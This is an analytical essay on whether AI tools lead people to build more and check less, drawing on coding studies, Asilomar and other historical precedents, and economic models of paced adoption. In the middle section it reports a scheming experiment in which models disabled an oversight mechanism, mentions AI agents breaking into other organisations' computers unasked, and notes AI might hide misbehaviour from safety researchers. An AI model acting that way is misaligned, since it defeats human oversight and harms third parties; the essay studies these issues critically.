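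Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, a Google research team. More than 80% said AI had made them more productive, but greater use of AI also went with more changes that teams had to reverse or patch after release. The article also describes a 2025 Harvard Business School paper, which indicated that AI led open-source developers to spend more time writing code and less time reviewing contributions and managing projects. This shift fits, on a small scale, the argument that people build more and check less when tools make building easier.

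Anthropic's staff said they supervise Claude closely, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. But the company's logs from February to August 2025 show people stepping in less often. The average number of human messages in a session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21. Either people were paying less attention or Claude needed less correction, and it isn't possible to tell which from the logs.

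Most of this evidence comes from projects where someone else might look at the code, whereas a person building alone has no reviewer to overload. Claroc's count of unprotected Grok-built apps shows that basic checks are often missing, but it doesn't measure how often people leave them out when they write the code themselves.

Security experiments with a comparison group mostly involve much older tools. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) reviews two well-known results. In one, roughly 40% of the programs that AI produced for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. In the other, people with AI assistance wrote less secure code but felt more confident. Current models write much better code, so the 40% figure is no longer reliable. People could still be overconfident, though, because that result concerns the people using the tools.

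*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 1.1 million public projects that adopted AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025, and calls it unlikely that all the resulting code gets a thorough human review. That is very plausible, but not all human-written code got one either, so volume alone does not show that people are checking carelessly.

### Whether people understand what they have made

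Anthropic's researchers tested understanding directly in an experiment published in January 2026. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a task using a programming library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. The engineers with AI finished slightly sooner, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. They averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the engineers without AI averaged 67%.

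Scientific American reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Engineers who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who relied on it to write the code. So the loss came partly from how people used the assistant, and a builder can still use AI to understand a program.

A quiz right after one task can't show what happens over years, and an engineer who can look something up may not need to remember it. But people need to be able to find errors to check an agent's work. Anthropic's staff study calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the skills that people may lose by relying on it. Some of the engineers now do certain tasks without AI to stay in practice.

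Understanding matters most when a program runs without errors but gives the wrong answer. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who noticed an invalid physical calculation while supervising a coding agent, even though the code had passed its numerical tests. More tests of the same kind would not have caught the error, and a user who didn't know the physics would have had no reason to doubt the result.

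### More papers, and hasty evidence

Scientists produce more with AI too. Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), analysed about two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They looked for traces of AI in the writing to identify when each author started using it. Afterwards, those authors posted about 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the site.

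The quality of papers became harder to judge. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but with a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. Editors can no longer treat polished writing as a rough sign of care, so they have to examine the research more closely just as more of it arrives. But researchers who used AI also cited a wider range of earlier work, which suggests they had not stopped reading.

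Research topics may be getting narrower. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research, because it clustered where data were plentiful. The papers go back decades, so "AI" here mostly means statistical methods for analysing data, not chatbots. Productive scientists may also be more likely to adopt new methods, in which case AI doesn't explain the whole threefold difference. AlphaFold, by contrast, widened the range of proteins that biologists could study.

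None of these figures shows whether researchers think less carefully before they publish. The best-known complaint about this in AI safety comes from Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), they criticised studies of AI scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. They compared these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

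A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers and journalists were thrilled. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed video of every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted what Nim did. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long, and in it he begged repeatedly for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

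Summerfield and colleagues blame hype, researchers who badly wanted a positive result, a reliance on anecdotes without control conditions, and the lack of a clear theory of what would count as language. They see similar problems in research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs", said that nothing else mattered, and gave them an opportunity to disable an oversight mechanism, which some did. Those models may just have been following an extreme instruction, so the experiment needs a comparison with a mild one.

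The critique doesn't dismiss the danger. It recommends better controls, clearer theories and less language that attributes human motives to models, and it accepts that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to, so the worry no longer rests on artificial experiments. Those incidents make it more important to find out why models behave this way, which will take more than anecdotes.

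The comparison with apes doesn't fit well with the argument that cheap tools lead people to check less. Washoe's trainers spent years raising her like a child, and this slow, expensive research still went ahead without proper controls. Prompting a chatbot is much faster and cheaper, which probably makes it easier to publish a striking transcript before anyone has thought of a more ordinary explanation, but the desire for a striking result can spoil slow research too.

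### When AI does the checking

People can also use AI to review code for flaws. Jellyfish, the company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, tried an AI reviewer called Bugbot on its own engineers' work. Jellyfish reported 20% fewer bugs per developer, and reviewers asked for 39% fewer changes, even though the engineers' output more than doubled. Pull requests took longer to get through, which Jellyfish attributes to human reviewers having more of them to review.

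This was a small trial that a company ran on its own staff, and the engineers who used Bugbot submitted pull requests that were 82% smaller than other people's. Small changes are easier to get right with or without an AI reviewer. Still, the result fits with other evidence that some people use AI for checking. Awan found that testing improved, and Anthropic's staff reported doing testing and documentation that they would otherwise have skipped. Just under half of the Anthropic security team's use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was for understanding existing code, including its security implications.

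*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that people actually carry out. AI tools can add to that capacity, since agents leave detailed logs, other AI systems can search those logs, and automating routine work gives researchers more time to read them. It is harder to tell whether researchers use that capacity enough, because a company might have them build more capable models in the time saved. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to record how researchers divide their time and to look back at how many errors review missed. Those records would show whether checking was keeping up with output.

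### How to test whether people think less about consequences

There is strong evidence that people produce more with AI, but the evidence on whether they check less is mixed. None of these studies recorded whether anyone asked whom a project might hurt, or dropped an idea because of the answer, so the claim that people think less about consequences is an inference. Tests and code reviews are a poor substitute for that information because they mainly show whether software does what its maker intended.

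*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) explains why the inference is plausible. The paper reviews 20 academic and popular sources on slowing down software development. Nearly all assumed that developers write their own code, so the time spent writing was also time to reflect. When an agent writes the code, developers have to set aside time to reflect. This is a good account of what could go wrong, but it doesn't show how often developers skip the reflection.

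Reichel and colleagues plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before important decisions, and review after the work is finished. The comparison should show when a pause helps developers catch an agent's mistakes. An experiment to test whether AI tools lead people to build more and check less has to start earlier, before anyone has decided what to build.

Researchers could recruit several hundred developers, give each of them the same twenty product ideas and two weeks, and pay them for every product that attracts users. Six of the ideas would contain a hidden problem that a developer could discover by reading background material or talking to volunteers who represent the people affected. Everyone would have the same AI agent. A randomly chosen half would get enough computing credit to build all twenty products, and the rest would get enough for only three. Nobody would have to work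 without AI, which avoids METR's recruitment problem. The comparison would isolate the effect of having to choose which products to build.

The researchers would record how long each person investigated an idea before building it, whom they talked to, and whether they published, redesigned or abandoned the six bad ideas. The researchers would have to stop the harmful versions from reaching real users. If the cheap-tools argument is right, the people with more credit should investigate each idea less, and a larger share of what they publish should have hidden problems. If they find the problems just as often by trying out prototypes, the advocates of building first are right about this kind of project.

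The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of the products from people with little credit had a hidden problem, and the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% in the other group. They would need about 350 published products from each group, which means at least 117 people in the group where each person can build only three. They would need more in practice, because products by the same person tend to have similar faults. For comparison, METR's original trial had 246 tasks.

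Half of each group could also get an AI system that looks for possible harms and suggests whom to consult. If the developers with this system investigated as much with plenty of credit as with little, it would suggest that making investigation easier can make up for making building easier.

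## How AI differs from earlier technologies

Even if AI tools lead people to build more and investigate less, societies may cope, as they have with powerful inventions before. That record is reassuring only to the extent that the earlier inventions resemble AI. Nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, medicines and social media are useful comparisons because the checks between their invention and use ranged from state ownership to almost nothing.

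### Fission, medicines and social media

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in December 1938. Within months the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, asked colleagues to keep related results secret. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published theirs anyway. Voluntary secrecy had failed, but bombs were still hard to build because less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that can fuel one. The US government needed more than 100,000 workers and about $2 billion to produce enough of that kind, along with plutonium, for the first bombs. In 1946 Congress made all such material government property. Eight decades after the first test, nine countries have nuclear weapons. The physics can't be made secret again, but inspectors can count the material needed to build a bomb.

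Drug companies must test new medicines in a series of trials before selling them. Until 1962, American companies had to show only that a new drug was safe. That year, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required evidence from controlled trials that it worked. A company now usually starts by giving the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. It then treats up to a few hundred patients, and finally compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in as many as several thousand. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. The trials still miss some harms. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after people had been taking it for five years, because a new trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

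Social media had almost no check of this kind. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) describes how the early internet grew under industry self-regulation, without burdensome rules or taxes. Zuckerberg launched Facebook from a Harvard dormitory in 2004 and needed nobody's approval. In September 2006 the company gave all its users a News Feed, which showed people's activity to their friends. Hundreds of thousands protested, and Facebook added privacy controls within days. Building first worked quite well in that case because the people affected noticed at once and could complain to the company. The results were terrible in Myanmar, where people used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya minority. In 2018, after more than 700,000 Rohingya had fled the country, the company accepted that it hadn't done enough to prevent this.

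### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about an experiment she was planning. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor rang Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). (Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH, during most of the controversy that followed.)

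Splicing soon became much easier, thanks to an enzyme that laboratories shared freely. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume.

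Fredrickson points out that the experiments that looked dangerous were also the ones that would show whether the danger was real. The scientists got around this by matching containment to estimated risk. Berg and four fellow organisers set out four levels of containment in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that June. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench. Those at the highest entered through airlocks, worked in cabinets with filtered exhaust and showered on the way out.

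For riskier work, researchers also had to use bacteria and viruses that could barely multiply outside a laboratory. This was probably the conference's best idea, since it let researchers learn from an experiment while making an escape much less serious. They had to postpone a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs. The organisers expected to revise all these restrictions and wanted them to be strictest at the beginning.

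The agreement was hasty. The evening before the vote, lawyers had alarmed the scientists with talk of negligence suits and outside regulators. Berg called for a show of hands as the lunch bell rang, although the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen protested that he hadn't seen the wording. Four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The next day an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

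NIH published full guidelines in June 1976, and researchers who ignored them risked losing their grants. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson preferred guidelines to laws partly because NIH could revise them more easily. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. In January 1979 NIH eased the rules for work with *E. coli* because no such experiment had done any harm. The pause had lasted about seven months, and the strictest rules just under four years.

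The table compares these cases with AI. It has separate rows for frontier models and for applications built with them, because the answers for the two differ so much.

| | What it took to build | Who could do it | How fast it spread | Could anyone recall it? | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Scarce material and huge factories | States | Nine countries in eight decades | The weapons, but not the knowledge | State ownership and inspection |
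| Recombinant DNA | Trained biologists, enzymes and bacteria | A few laboratories at first, now many | First medicine on sale about nine years after the first splicing | Laboratory stocks, but probably not an escaped organism | A moratorium, then containment rules |
| Medicines | Years of research and trials | Mostly companies | Slowly before approval, often fast afterwards | Unused pills, but not doses taken | Trials in phases and a regulator |
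| Social media | A website, and later data centres | Almost any programmer | Facebook had a billion monthly users in under nine years | Features, but not their effects | Almost none |
| Frontier AI models | Vast computing power and expert staff | A handful of companies | OpenAI had a billion users in under four years | Yes, unless the weights are public | Mainly the company's own tests, with some outside testing |
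| Applications built with AI | A description in ordinary language | Almost anyone | Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents in five days | The code, but not leaked data | Usually none |

### Cheap to enter and cheap to copy

Low barriers to entry are only partly new. Zuckerberg needed little more than a computer to start Facebook, but he had to know how to program, whereas Moltbook's builder wrote no code. The need for skill used to act as a check, because people who spend years learning a craft usually learn its safety rules too. But this check was unreliable. Fredrickson says many molecular biologists of the time had received only rudimentary instruction in handling dangerous germs, and some moved virus cultures by sucking them up a glass tube.

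Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. The claim that anyone can now build with AI is therefore much truer of users and developers than of frontier companies, which are more like states with uranium plants because few others have the resources to do the same work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats limits on computing power as the most robust way to control access to AI systems that do science, since algorithms and data are easy to copy.

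But chips are a less durable barrier than uranium. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the amount needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling roughly threefold a year. If both trends hold for three years, the leading model will use about 90 times as much computation as today's (4.5³), but matching today's will take only a twenty-seventh as much as it does now (1/3³). Hundreds of companies could then afford a capability that only five can afford now. Controls on computing power can allow time for safeguards, but a fixed threshold covers a dangerous capability for only a few years before the computation needed falls below it.

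Copying a finished AI model costs almost nothing, whereas every bomb needs its own uranium and every patient needs their own pills. Recombinant DNA is closer to AI in this respect, because bacteria copy themselves. Before the Asilomar conference, the biologist Sydney Brenner warned that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious", as Cobb recalls in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025). The remedy adopted at Asilomar was to use an organism that could hardly live outside the laboratory. A company gets similar protection by keeping a model's weights on its own computers, but loses it if someone steals or publishes them.

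AI is more unusual in how useful a copy is. A stranger who obtains a capable model can put it to skilled work that afternoon, or run a thousand copies if they can pay for the computers. Facebook's code would give them only an empty website, because the value lay in the users.

### Use across every field

People use the same model for so many things that it is hard to know what to test. A trial of insulin measures blood sugar and looks for a manageable list of side effects. People use a chatbot for homework, tax returns and advice about divorce, and no single trial could measure the effects of all of these. Electricity and computers were general technologies too, but people usually used them in a particular product, such as a kettle or a cash register, which somebody could test for its purpose.

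AI products can reach so many people that a serious harm too rare to appear in a trial could still affect a large number of users. If a harm affects a fraction *p* of users, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So a trial of 3,000 people that finds no cases can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, and 1 in 1,000 of them is 1.2 million people.

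AI companies have an advantage over drug companies in detecting rare harms, because they could give a new model to 3 million people in a day. If they found no cases of a harm, the upper limit on its frequency would be about 1 in a million. But this works only for harms that a company can recognise in its own records. In a drug trial, researchers follow the patients and compare them with people who didn't get the drug, whereas a chatbot company rarely learns whether the chatbot's advice about a divorce turned out to be bad.

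### How fast AI is spreading

OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT, CTV News reported. Facebook took from February 2004 to October 2012 to reach a billion monthly users. The comparison somewhat exaggerates AI's lead, because fewer than a billion people were online when Facebook started. By 2012, Facebook's billion users were about 40% of everyone on the internet, while OpenAI's billion is closer to a sixth. ChatGPT spread so quickly partly because people already had the phones, connections and habits to use it. Whatever the cause, the faster spread leaves less time to study the effects before everyone is using it.

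Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using it, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures are much higher than those from earlier in 2025, but the two are not directly comparable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the survey used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function.

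A count of firms also gives a tiny shop the same weight as Walmart. Suppose nine firms with 5 employees each don't use AI and one firm with 55 does. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but they employ 55% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds in the Census data that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that by August 2026 the share of firms using AI ranged from about a fifth among the smallest to more than a third among the largest.

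Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in a November 2025 survey used generative AI for work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools every day. The survey questions differ, but part of the gap between individuals and firms is probably due to employees using chatbots that their employers have never formally adopted. Nobody at such a firm has had to decide whether the tool is suitable, so the institutional check that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on may never happen.

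Even the figures for firms are a poor measure of how deeply they use AI, because a business counts as a user if it has used AI for anything in the past two weeks. One employee using it to write an advertisement would be enough. Reorganising work around a new technology takes much longer. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories around 1900 and passed half only about twenty years later. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with a motor. The big gains came when they redesigned the factory so that each machine had its own motor.

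AI may go through the same stages as earlier technologies more quickly, but companies still have to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and work out who is responsible for mistakes. The need for these changes is good evidence against predictions that AI will transform every workplace within a year or two, although break-ins and similar harms can happen before companies adapt.

### A tool that speeds the building of its successors

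People have long used technologies to make better ones. Engineers design computer chips on computers, and biologists used gene splicing to make safer bacteria for more gene splicing. But human researchers did much of the work in each round of improvement, which limited how quickly the next could follow.

Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. If AI does half the work, research is twice as fast. At 90% it is ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. So the early stages of automation look like an ordinary improvement in tools, and most of the acceleration comes when people do very little of the work. The formula overstates the speedup, because experiments also need computers and time to run. Still, it shows why a long history of gradual improvement is poor evidence about what happens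 as automation nears completion.

The difference matters for oversight because not everything will speed up at the same rate. Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to automate than capabilities research, since an AI system might hide its misbehaviour, making progress on safety difficult to measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical history of nuclear weapons that runs ten times as fast as the real one. In it, about 200 days separate the discovery of fission from the first test of a bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

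None of the four earlier technologies could take over the research that produced it. If AI does, that will be its clearest difference from them. The other differences are mostly of degree, although AI is unusual in combining them.

### Earlier inventions that people did not understand

Building first and learning about the effects later is older than AI. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. In May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate.

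The committee reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But it had only about seven months to investigate, and lead poisoning can take years to show. It warned that wider use might create new dangers and asked for further studies. Sales resumed, and for decades most of the research came from an industry-funded laboratory. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Leaded petrol had a pause and an expert review, as recombinant DNA did fifty years later, but it lacked independent research afterwards and someone ready to change the rules in response.

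Midgley also led the work that produced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases that could poison people or catch fire, and CFCs did neither. In a public demonstration, Midgley inhaled some and blew out a candle with it. (At Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, Cobb heard a researcher propose a similar demonstration, saying he would happily drink a mixture containing his synthetic microbe.) In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs two years later. One of the most common CFCs stays in the atmosphere for about a century, so the restrictions could not remove what people had already released.

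These cases are evidence against the idea that AI development is uniquely reckless, but they differ on whether investigating first would have helped. A longer and more independent study of leaded petrol might well have prevented great harm, because the danger was partly known. An equally careful study of CFCs in 1928 would almost certainly have approved them, since nobody knew to ask about the ozone layer. The useful safeguards against CFCs were scientists who kept looking for 46 years and governments that acted on what they found. AI changes every few months, which leaves much less time to find harms and respond to them.

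### Whether Asilomar is a model for AI

Asilomar is a popular precedent for AI rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits it with allowing decades of research without a documented public health incident, and argues for governing AI before deployment. But that safety record is weak evidence that the rules prevented harm. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that fears of Frankenstein-type microbes "appear to have been greatly overstated". If so, the record might have been just as good without the rules. Asilomar is better evidence that a field can be cautious and still make progress. Its rules started strict and loosened with experience, and they didn't stop biologists from making human insulin and new vaccines.

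Whether AI companies could repeat this depends on whether they share the conditions that made it possible. Michael Imperiale told NPR that only "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of biology in 1975, which made it possible to keep it more or less under control. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), he adds that the tools are now so cheap and widespread that he finds it hard to imagine another such meeting. His view fits what happened at the anniversary conference, where the 300 participants had far more varied backgrounds and a much longer agenda. Cobb reports that they couldn't agree on a single statement for each main theme. They instead published 27 separate appeals, each of which needed support from only a tenth of those present.

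The millions of people who build applications with AI could never hold a meeting like Asilomar, but the leaders of the frontier companies are few enough to fit in one room, and six companies have already signed an accord at the White House. However, most of the biologists at Asilomar depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce their agreement, which had started as voluntary. No grant agency has that power over a company funded by investors.

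Commercial interests were already involved in gene splicing by the time of the Asilomar conference. Cobb notes that scientists from Merck and General Electric attended. Stanford had applied for a patent on basic splicing techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Berg knew about the application before the conference and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. One of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The next year, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene broke the NIH rules by using a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. They kept working with the results for a time after discovering the mistake, and later destroyed them. Commercial pressure was therefore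 straining the rules within two years of the conference, even though the sums involved were tiny compared with those at today's AI companies.

Accounts differ on why private laboratories followed the NIH rules. Imperiale and Casadevall say companies complied voluntarily, while the National Library of Medicine says federal agencies used their powers to make them comply. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, gives most of the credit to local government. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted recombinant DNA work for three months and set up a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board's January 1977 report went further than the NIH guidelines. Companies came to see the city's rules as an advantage because they knew what was required and could plan accordingly. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their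 own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

Asilomar had left such people out. The organisers excluded genetic engineering of humans and military uses, and decided against inviting a biologist who wanted to discuss social consequences. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that scientists who govern themselves may win autonomy in the short run but create distrust later. Cambridge's experience suggests that including the public needn't stop the work. But its review board dealt with a few laboratories in one city, which is far easier than overseeing a model that a billion people use.

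Cobb concludes that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes commercial, and thinks it is already too late to do much to restrict AI. This is too gloomy as a general rule, since Congress imposed controlled trials on a large and profitable drug industry in 1962, although it took thalidomide to make that happen. But Cobb's point suggests that something like Asilomar would have the best chance before a technology is making money. Biologists have recently called for a moratorium on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which might evade normal immune responses. Nobody has made or profited from one yet. The closest equivalent in AI is full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei says isn't yet possible and which only a few companies could soon attempt. But those companies already use milder forms to keep up with one another, so they would have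 more to give up than the biologists did in 1974.

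## What is learned by waiting and what only by building

In 1974, biologists deferred their riskiest gene-splicing experiments. They can't have learned much about the danger from the pause, because nobody was supposed to be doing those experiments, but they used the time to agree on containment. The evidence that let NIH relax its rules in 1979 came from experiments researchers had done under those rules. The pause was probably still worthwhile, because it made the later experiments safer.

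People can find out what a technology does by building it or using it more widely (learning by doing), or by letting time pass without expanding it (learning by waiting). If a side effect takes five years to appear, a million extra users won't reveal it any sooner. But a company's staff could test a chatbot for five years and never think of a fraud that a stranger invents in the first week after its release. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on which kind of learning is needed.

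### A worked example

Suppose a company could use a new technology for two years. There is a 0.9 chance that it is safe, in which case it brings a benefit of 10 a year. Otherwise it does harm of 100, which nobody can undo. Releasing it to everyone now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 18 − 10 = 8.

If the company waits a year and learns whether the technology is safe, it releases the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the company learns nothing in that year, a release in the second year would be worth 9 − 10 = −1, so it should drop the project and get 0.

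The company could also start with a tenth of the users, which cuts the first year's benefit to 1 and the possible harm to 10. If this trial shows whether the harm is real, the company then expands to everyone or withdraws. The average value is 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 10 = 9.9 − 1 = 8.9.

| What reveals the truth within a year | Release to everyone now | Wait a year | Start with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
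| Time alone | 8 | **9** | 8.9 |
| Use by a tenth of the users | 8 | 0 | **8.9** |
| Neither | **8** | 0 | 0.8 |

The chance of danger and the size of the harm are the same in every row, but the best choice differs. In the bottom row, if the company starts by serving only a tenth, it does best to stay at a tenth, which is worth a tenth of 8. The values in the table are averages, and someone who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome might reject an immediate release even in the bottom row.

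Real investigations usually reveal something, but not everything. A year's delay loses benefits worth 9 on average and can prevent an average harm of at most 10, so waiting is better than immediate release only if it has more than a 90% chance of exposing the danger. But if the investigation takes a tenth of a year, the delay loses only 0.9, and a 10% chance of exposing the danger is enough to justify it. This is a good reason to prefer short checks aimed at a particular question to long general pauses.

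### Learning with time or with use

Economists who have modelled the choice reach opposite conclusions about AI, largely because they make different assumptions about where information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that speeds up economic growth but might be disastrous. They assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe, so industries should adopt it gradually, beginning where it could do the least damage.

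They illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and an average wait of 20 years if it is. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. They also assume that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and that half the industries using the technology couldn't go back. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. At 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60.

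Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. They expect a more capable technology to do more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total. The result reverses for industries in which the damage would be small compared with the output. The figure of 60 years also depends on a danger that takes decades to appear, so it shouldn't be read as advice about chatbots.

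In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls discovering harms without using the technology "lab learning" and asks what changes if only use reveals them. In that case, his model sets the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equal to the share of people using it. If people can stop using it later, a regulator may want them to adopt it sooner, even when the regulator expects a loss at first.

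For example, suppose a technology has a 40% chance of being harmful. It brings a benefit of 10 a year, but if it is harmful, it also does damage of 30 a year until people give it up. The first year is worth 10 − 12 = −2 on average. After a year of full use, people know whether the technology is harmful, and there is a 60% chance that it is safe and they can use it for a second year worth 10. That adds 6 on average, so trying the technology is worth 4 overall.

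If adoption can't be reversed, Gans's advice is more cautious. An optimistic regulator should hold adoption back somewhat, while a mildly pessimistic one, who would otherwise have refused, may allow a little use to learn from it.

Gans points out that laboratory testing works well for medicines and building materials because they behave much the same outside the laboratory as inside it. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A chatbot might discourage pupils at first by disrupting how schools assess them, then give them a better tutor in the long run. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have broader effects once everyone uses it.

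Neither assumption suits every harm. Time alone seems unlikely to reveal the effects of a product that nobody uses. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early adoption may also teach something. Gans's practical advice is milder than his model might suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their regulator determines whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

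### Technology speed limits

Earlier models allowed for either learning by waiting or learning by doing, but *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. A firm's path can be drawn on a chart with time along the bottom and the level of a technology, meaning how far the firm has developed or deployed it, up the side. The firm starts at the bottom left, moves right as time passes, and moves up whenever it scales up the technology. Both movements reveal information, and some side effects become visible only after enough of both.

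The firm can never move down. Koh and Sanguanmoo justified this assumption in an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by noting that once people have learned to build bombs, they will always know how. The assumption is realistic for discoveries, but less so for access to a model on a company's own computers, because the company can withdraw that access.

In the model, the technology is either good or bad, and the further the firm takes it, the more society gains or loses. The firm also gains from a good technology and loses from a bad one, but its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the gains. Suppose the firm in the worked example keeps all the benefits and bears a fifth of the harm. It values immediate release at 18 − 2 = 16 and waiting at 9, so it won't wait even when a year would reveal whether the technology is good or bad. It would prefer to wait only if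 it bore more than nine tenths of the harm.

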